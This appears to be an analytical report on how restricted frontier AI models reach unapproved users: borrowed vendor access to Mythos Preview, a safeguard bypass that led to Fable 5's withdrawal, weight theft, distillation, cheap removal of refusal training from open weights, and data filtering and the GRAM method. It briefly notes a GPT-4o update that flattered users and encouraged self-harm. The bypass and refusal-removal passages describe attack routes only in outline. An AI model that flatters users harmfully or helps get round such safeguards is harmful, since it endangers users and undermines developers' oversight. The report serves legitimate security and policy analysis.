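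Approved users have complaints too. paddo cites one commenter who reported being in Anthropic's programme and still finding Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks. Another said that the company lifts safeguards for whole organisations, not individual users. If so, one approval could cover thousands of employees who never need the permissive version, and each of their accounts would be worth stealing. paddo notes that these are two anecdotes, and they are little evidence for judging a programme.

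Anthropic's rules on stored data caused wider objections. From June, it required all prompts and answers for Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. The records help Anthropic find new jailbreaks, false alarms, and attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, and that it would log every time a person looked at it and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

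Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised businesses it would store nothing, and that customers could not opt out. A law firm or hospital may have made the same promise to its own clients. Forrester also noted that 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now close together. This second argument is weak, because the order concerned access to models before release, not customers' conversations, but the objection about broken agreements does not depend on it.

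Anthropic has since partly relaxed its retention policy. It still keeps data for 30 days by default, but it is preparing a system to run automated safety checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. This exception complies with the contracts, but for now Anthropic cannot search those customers' past conversations for attacks that its classifiers missed.

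Forrester also complained that businesses depend on a safeguard they don't operate. Anthropic decides what the classifiers block and how sensitive they are, so an update can unexpectedly change how a tool works for the security team that relies on it. Forrester predicted that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for bypassing the fallback. A filter that mostly stops honest specialists gives them a reason to learn to evade it, and their attempts would look much like an attacker's. Quick and fair verification therefore improves security as well as convenience, because it gives honest users a better option than evading the filter.

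## How restricted versions reach unapproved users

Quick verification does not stop people who would never apply, or whom the developer would reject, from getting a permissive version or something close to it. They can use an approved person's access, bypass the public version's safeguards, obtain a copy of the weights, or train their own model on the restricted model's answers.

The routes differ most in how much the developer can undo. When people borrow access or use a bypass, the model stays hosted, so the developer can cut them off. Someone who has copied the weights or finished distilling a model can keep using the result without the developer.

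| Route | What gets out | Whether the developer can reverse it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | Use of the permissive version | Yes, by closing the access, though answers already given stay out | Secure logins, monitoring, fewer users |
| Bypassed safeguards | Some abilities that the public version should block | Yes, by repairing the filter or withdrawing the model, with the same exception | Several layers of safeguards, rewards for reporting bypasses |
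| Copied weights | The whole model | No | Few copies, few people with access, limits on outgoing data |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability, inside another model | Only by cutting off future answers | Detecting and blocking bulk collection |

### Using someone else's access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for selected partners only. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The group therefore had access for about two weeks before this became public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that an employee of an Anthropic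 contractor appears to have helped.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks. The word "leaked" in the title is misleading, because nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The group could send requests to the model, as a partner could, until someone closed the connection. That is much less serious than a leak of the weights, although closing the connection would not have undone any working attack the model had already written for them.

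For two weeks, unapproved people used a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's wording suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the access from Bloomberg. If so, the company failed to detect the access as well as to prevent it. A developer can record every request to a hosted model, but requests made through an approved vendor may look like the vendor's own work. Giving each person separate credentials would help, as would checking whether a vendor's use of the model matches the job it was hired for. The phishing-resistant logins that OpenAI requires for its most permissive models protect against stolen passwords, but they don't stop an employee from willingly lending access.

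David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible. Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. This does not follow, because the group had an insider's help and its success doesn't show whether a foreign government has gained access. Still, a developer might sensibly assume that one has when planning its security.

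### What a longer list does to the odds

Lindner said that each organisation added to the list made unauthorised access more likely. Suppose each approved organisation independently has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations is compromised in a year is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Invented example, over one year | 50 organisations | 1,000 organisations |
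|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise, at 1% each | 39.5% | over 99.99% |
| Average number of compromises, at 1% each | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one compromise, at 0.1% each | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| Average number of compromises, at 0.1% each | 0.05 | 1 |

If a programme grows from 50 organisations to 1,000, each organisation would have to be about 20 times as secure to keep the odds of unapproved access from rising. Average security seems more likely to fall, since a programme that starts with the largest technology companies will probably add members with smaller security teams. A list of 1,000 is plausible, since Google already counts more than 650 partners in its programme.

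Real organisations are not independent. If many use the same contractor, a single failure could expose them all. For the same individual risks, this makes a year without any compromise more likely than in the table, but in years when compromises do occur, they affect more organisations on average. The number of people with accounts also matters, and one large bank may have more such users than fifty small firms combined.

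Even so, a longer list can still be justified when a compromise somewhere is almost certain. Each new member can find and repair flaws in its own software, and the developer of a hosted model can make compromises shorter. If intruders keep their access for two weeks on average, ten compromises in a year add up to 20 weeks of unauthorised use. If the developer notices and ends each one within a day, the total is at most ten days. The developer can limit unauthorised use this way only because the users do not hold the weights. If they did, one compromise could release the model permanently, and better monitoring afterwards would not help.

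### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Limiting a model to approved users achieves little if everyone else can bypass the filter on the public version. In June 2026, the US government feared a similar bypass, and two of Anthropic's models went offline three days after their launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using both models.

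The order concerned foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that day, including American companies. The suspension covered Mythos 5 even though that version had no cybersecurity classifier and its users therefore had no need of the bypass.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more permissive model, to a set of US organisations, which *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was then still offline after two weeks of intensive negotiations, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the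 next day, 19 days after its withdrawal, but Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

This order of return makes sense if who uses the model matters more than how strict its filter is. Giving a few vetted organisations an unfiltered model may be less risky than giving millions of unvetted people a model whose filter has a known weakness. The order also showed that the government was willing to decide who could use a commercial model. Whether that amounts to licensing is a separate legal question.

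The bypass may not have been serious enough to justify all this. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and involved only routine defensive work.

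The company obviously wanted to reach that conclusion, but it named the models, so the government or Amazon could repeat the comparison without relying on the company's word. I put more weight on this comparison than on the general assurances in the same post.

The government's position was also harder in June than it looks in hindsight. The model was three days old, and officials had evidence that its filter had failed at least once but no agreed way to judge how bad the failure was.

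Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and does not measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

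The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, had managed the same tasks in Anthropic's comparison. Even if Opus 4.8 refused, someone who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got could have used any of several other weaker models. On Anthropic's own evidence, the repair added little security. Its main benefit may have been to give the government a reason to let the model return.

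Anthropic has a better argument for strict classifiers in general. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A person who gets slightly past the filter reaches only these harmless requests, and would need a much stronger bypass to reach the dangerous ones. The margin causes some false alarms but protects against bypasses, a benefit that a simple count of blocked and missed sessions leaves out. Outsiders cannot see where the margin ends, however, so they depend on Anthropic to tell them whether a particular bypass stayed inside it.

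Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale could give governments options between doing nothing and shutting a model down, but the companies writing it sell or host AI models. Anthropic also opened a programme for security researchers to report new bypasses of Fable 5.

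### Copied weights

No company can do to a copied model what Anthropic did to Fable 5 on 12 June. Meta learned this with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It announced LLaMA in February 2023 for non-commercial research and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on an internet forum for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those on people's own computers.

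Meta had given approved users the LLaMA weights, so nobody had to break into the company to obtain them. The licence limited the model to research, but nothing in the file enforced that condition. Because every approved user held a copy, one compromise was enough for the weights to reach unapproved users. The damage to Meta was limited, since it soon chose to publish the weights of later models.

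Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not send customers the weights of their strongest models, so a copy would have to come from a thief or an insider. The standard reference on preventing this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
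- Level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND gives rough estimates of the attackers' resources. At level 3, the attackers are about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and at level 5 they are about a thousand people with up to $1 billion. RAND judged that developers could not reach level 5 without help from governments.

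The security standards labs had in place at the start of 2026 fall well short of that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and the most sophisticated insiders, so the standard does not fully match even RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in 2025, recommends level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research, but it does not establish what level Google has achieved.

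One of Anthropic's protections is a limit on the rate of outgoing data, which makes model weights slow to steal because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second (an invented figure), a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, during which an alarm could go off. The limit does not stop a thief who can carry away a disk or switch the limit off.

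RAND also recommends keeping weights in few places and giving few people access to them, but selling a model is a reason to run it in more places. Customers can use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic, and every additional place that runs the model needs the same protection.

RAND's levels may also need revision because they date from 2024, before any model had Astra's hacking abilities, and describe attackers by staff and budget. A small group with such a model might manage what RAND expected of a much larger group. Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities first, so the net effect is uncertain, but a developer's claim to meet level 3 gives less assurance if level 3 attackers have improved since the claim was made.

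### Distillation

Distillation doesn't require stealing a model's weights, because it trains another model on the answers the developer's model gives to users. In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. This cost less than $600 and produced an assistant that followed instructions fairly well.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a later case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a method known as distillation. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult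 answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. The university's researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation copies selected skills, not everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing. The new model's developer decides what it will refuse, so Anthropic warns that abilities close to its own models' could spread without appropriate safeguards. The filters on a public version give some indirect protection, because a company distilling Fable 5 does not see the hacking answers that the classifiers block. The company can still learn from the model's general programming skill. An internal model that outsiders cannot query is safe from direct distillation until release.

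PBS reports that in February 2026 OpenAI complained to US lawmakers about Chinese companies, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other China-based laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the advisory, the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

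The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US agencies accuse DeepSeek of organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models. Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen family, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

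China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory's claims as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. The US official said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

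Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, many American companies have distilled Chinese models. That would weaken any American claim that distillation is wrong in itself. It does less to answer the complaint about broken terms, because many Chinese models are open-weight and a company may be able to train on their output without breaking an agreement.

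### How much distillation explains

The agencies wrote in the advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, called it only "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress, according to Just Security.

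The amount of data does not settle how much distillation helped. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a company had taken five billion tokens from American models (an invented figure within the advisory's "billions"), they would make up about one part in 3,000 of a dataset that size. But companies would use these answers mostly in post-training, which needs far less data, and where a few thousand good examples can change a model a great deal. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the two, which the Chinese companies could do but outsiders mostly cannot.

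The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's famously low training cost figure of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

Some distillation seems to get past strong defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases, from cyberattacks to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was a case of distillation. The lack of other reported misuse of these models is slightly encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of that period, and the company can report only what it detects.

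Blocking distillers is difficult because each request may look like an ordinary question. Suspicious requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead, which limits what a distiller can learn. But Opus 4.8 is still a very capable model, and according to the advisory, Z.AI distilled Claude Opus models, among others. As another defence, the agencies suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That seems worse than an open refusal, which an honest customer can dispute.

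Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible if he means that a company that relies on answers from American models would fall behind once it stopped getting them. But the company's existing models would keep what they had learned, and any models whose weights it had published would remain available.

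## Restrictions inside downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Before publishing them, Moonshot could have added a classifier, closed a suspicious account or withdrawn the model. It can still take these steps on its own servers, but they don't affect people who download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

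### Safeguards that depend on hosting

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the usual safeguards fail once a model's weights can be downloaded. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Vetting has no effect because users don't need an account, and the developer cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers.

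A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the copies already downloaded would keep working.

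Open release removes the distinction between sandbox and production models because the developer no longer controls either environment. A university can study the model in isolation while a start-up builds a product on the same weights and someone else trains the model to stop refusing requests.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. But people can rent computers or pay a hosting company that already runs the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares the cost of long simulated attacks on a company network. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,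 which did not get as far. A hosting company can add its own filters, but customers can switch to another host.

### How long refusals last

Refusal training comes with the weights, but removing it can be cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish trained the refusals out of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Kimi K3 is 40 times that size and would cost more to retrain, but only one person has to pay for it, because everyone else can download the result.

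Casper and colleagues count thousands of shared open-weight text models trained specifically to disable the safeguards. Jinx, the helpful-only variant that Zhao and Dong made for researchers, is another model of this kind. Further training can weaken refusals even when its purpose is harmless. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can hope only to make removing them harder.

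Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their restrictions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can be used to cure or to harm). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and these refusals hardly interfered with AISI's tests.

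Those results partly reflect the developers' choices. Z.ai, which makes GLM, could have trained its model to refuse more. Refusals would have stopped casual users who never alter a model, which has some value. But a developer has less reason to spend money on refusals if it expects others to remove them, and they would not stop the people it should worry about most.

### Filtering the training data

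A developer can instead keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability through data filtering, which leaves documents on subjects such as biological weapons out of the training data. Users cannot prompt the model to reveal information it never learned, and an attacker who wants it to have that information must supply it.

Filtering training data works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues review studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. They conclude that filtering can keep a model from learning about a whole scientific field, but does little to instil general tendencies such as politeness or refusing harmful requests. Filtering can take little compute. One team's filtering used less than 1% as much compute as its training did, although it also removed many harmless documents.

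Hacking ability is hard to restrict because attack and defence use much the same knowledge, and both rely on ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent test so far. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

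Moonshot then compared versions on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

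The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved its score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. A criminal who can attack many targets would hardly notice a drop in the success rate from about 90% to about 80%.

One likely reason is that the model learned to hack largely by learning to program. The other is that Moonshot may have started filtering too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the sizes of the two models that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training. If so, the base had probably been trained on a lot of material about hacking before Moonshot started to filter, and the experiment is weak evidence about filtering from the beginning, which might work much better.

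The scores also don't measure how easily somebody could reverse the cuts, which matters most for an open release. Moonshot could test this by giving both versions a small amount of extra training on hacking and measuring how quickly the gap closed. If it closed within hours, the filter would offer little more protection than training the model to refuse.

An outside test is consistent with Moonshot's scores. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the leading models at hacking. Its filtered successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks and was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

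So the release did extend what anyone can download, at least on those networks, even though Moonshot had made the model weaker than it could have been. Moonshot can fairly answer that its promise concerned the absolute frontier, where closed models are still ahead. But that standard is generous, because it permits any open-weight release that is weaker than the best closed model, which keeps improving.

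### GRAM and removable knowledge

Filtering also produces only one model per training run, so a developer that wants a public version without virology and another for approved biologists has to train twice, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from one run. AE Studio, a technology company, developed the method with Anthropic and named it GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules).

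The model starts as an ordinary language model, made of layers of simple units called neurons. GRAM then adds three things:

1. Before training, the researchers add extra neurons to every layer and divide them into groups, or modules, with one module for each dangerous subject.
2. During training, general text teaches the general part of the model in the usual way. When the model reads a virology paper, it uses both its general knowledge and the virology module to predict the next word, but the resulting corrections go mainly to the virology module.
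3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or keeps it, depending on who will use the model.

The second step contributes most to isolating the virology. In normal training, each correction spreads across the whole network, so nobody can later locate the virology within it. GRAM often freezes the general weights while the model trains on virology, and what the model learns collects in the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as always frozen during this training, but in the technical account the researchers can choose how often to freeze them, and freezing them more often isolates the subject better.

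The researchers also occasionally switch on a random module while the model trains on general text. Otherwise the general part might come to depend on a particular set of modules, and deleting one could damage everything else.

#### Sixteen versions from one run

Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 possible versions of the model. A developer using filtered data would need 16 training runs to produce them all, or 32 if a fifth subject were added, while GRAM would need one run in either case.

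The researchers compared only five of the 16 available versions with filtered models: the version with no modules and the four with one module each. They also found that the model handled virology as well with all four modules switched on as with the virology module alone. This is encouraging for the remaining ten combinations, which they did not compare directly.

#### The three experiments

The first experiment used two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics, such as aliens. The researchers gave each of four topics its own module in a small model of 26 million parameters. When they deleted a topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic almost exactly as badly as a model that had never been trained on any.

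The second experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The four subjects to be removed were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, which stood in for specialised dangerous code. The text on each subject amounted to only about 0.25% as much as the general text. Deleting a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything.

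The researchers then retrained the models on harmful data, as an attacker might, to restore the missing knowledge. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. They also tried "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to forget a subject. After retraining, the unlearned model was almost as good at the forbidden subjects as a model that had never undergone unlearning, so the unlearning had hidden the knowledge without removing it. This is the most important result for open weights because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

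The third experiment repeated the method at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To compare results across sizes, the researchers scored each model by the fraction of training that an ordinary model of the same size needed to predict virology text equally well. A score of 0.5 means half the training. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the scores on removed subjects fell as the models grew.

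The falling scores compare each model with an unrestricted model of the same size, and larger models start from a higher level. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters to anyone worried that a model will help make a pathogen.

#### Compared with add-ons and imperfect labels

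A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. Developers train a model on filtered data, then train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each dangerous subject. GRAM did better in two situations, one of which was when the researchers switched on several subjects at once. Performance fell in every subject when they combined adapters, whereas GRAM's modules worked together.

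In the other situation, half the training data had no labels. This is closer to real conditions, because text on the web isn't labelled by subject. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM switches on all its modules for unlabelled text, and the relevant module learns much more from it than the others do. Deleting that module then removes more of the model's knowledge of the subject than filtering would have.

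#### Limits

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. They also measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that predicts virology papers badly would probably also do badly at practical virology tasks, but nobody has tested this.

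Some knowledge may also be too entangled with other knowledge to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that hacking is an example, because a model with strong general programming skills may work out an attack without having read much about attacks. Virology depends more on particular facts, so it is a better candidate for removal. Even then, a user could give the model textbooks or let it search the web, and a capable model might use them well.

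With a hosted model, GRAM would let a developer give the public a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge, instead of relying on a classifier to intercept questions about it. With an open-weight model, the developer would delete the modules before publishing. AE Studio has relayed a proposal by its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, for the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model with the dangerous abilities removed. Rosenblatt calls refusals "safety theater" because the knowledge stays in the weights. He has an obvious interest in the method, and the proposal depends on GRAM working on models several hundred times larger than any his company has tried it on.

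### Why publish weights at all

Publishing a capable model's weights has advantages, including for safety, even though filtering is imperfect and every other restriction can be removed. Some research requires access to the weights, and without open weights, researchers outside the large companies can study only what a developer lets them see. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. AISI relies on open weights for some of its research.

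Users also become less dependent on a few companies. An organisation that runs its own model can keep its data to itself, adapt the model to its work and count on the model staying the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate of open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. Competition also lowers prices. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

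The argument that open models help defenders is more contested. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

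Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, and the slow repairs in Anthropic's programme support this view. Most defenders are shorter of staff than of models. The Hugging Face case is still some evidence that open models can help defenders, since a capable company found one useful while under attack. But Hugging Face has engineers who know AI well, and most organisations don't.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers cannot withdraw those models or block the people who use them.

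Most of the benefits of open models do not require the dangerous abilities. A farmer with a sick cassava plant does not need a model that can write exploits, and neither does a broadcaster. This is a good argument for filtering before release, and it seems to me fairly convincing in biology. Cyber defence is the exception, because checking that a flaw is real often means exploiting it. A developer who removes hacking ability from an open model removes it for hospitals as well as ransomware gangs, and cannot restore it for hospitals alone.

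### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed and open models sets a rough limit on how long a restriction on a closed model is useful.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall lag with an index of general ability. He counted each open model's lag from the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

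Kimi had not changed in that month. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. A figure of "three months" therefore applies to a particular date, though it is in line with earlier figures. Raschka estimates that several major open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind on the day they came out.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data and raise the scores of models trained on them. Epoch AI's own estimates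 of the lag, collected in *Open-weight models*, were three months on average in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks a model can complete | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
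| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All of these figures count from the day a closed model launched or became available. The companies' internal models may have reached the same level earlier, as Raschka notes, so the gap between the best model inside a laboratory and the best downloadable one may be larger than the table shows.

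### How long a restriction lasts

On these figures, keeping a general ability behind a developer's own safeguards delays its spread by about three months, or about half a year for hacking ability. Claude Mythos Preview provides a test of the half-year estimate. Going by Epoch AI's lag, open models should have caught up with it by early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found that the Kimi model matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the three new networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which seems safe to assume, the estimate was about right.

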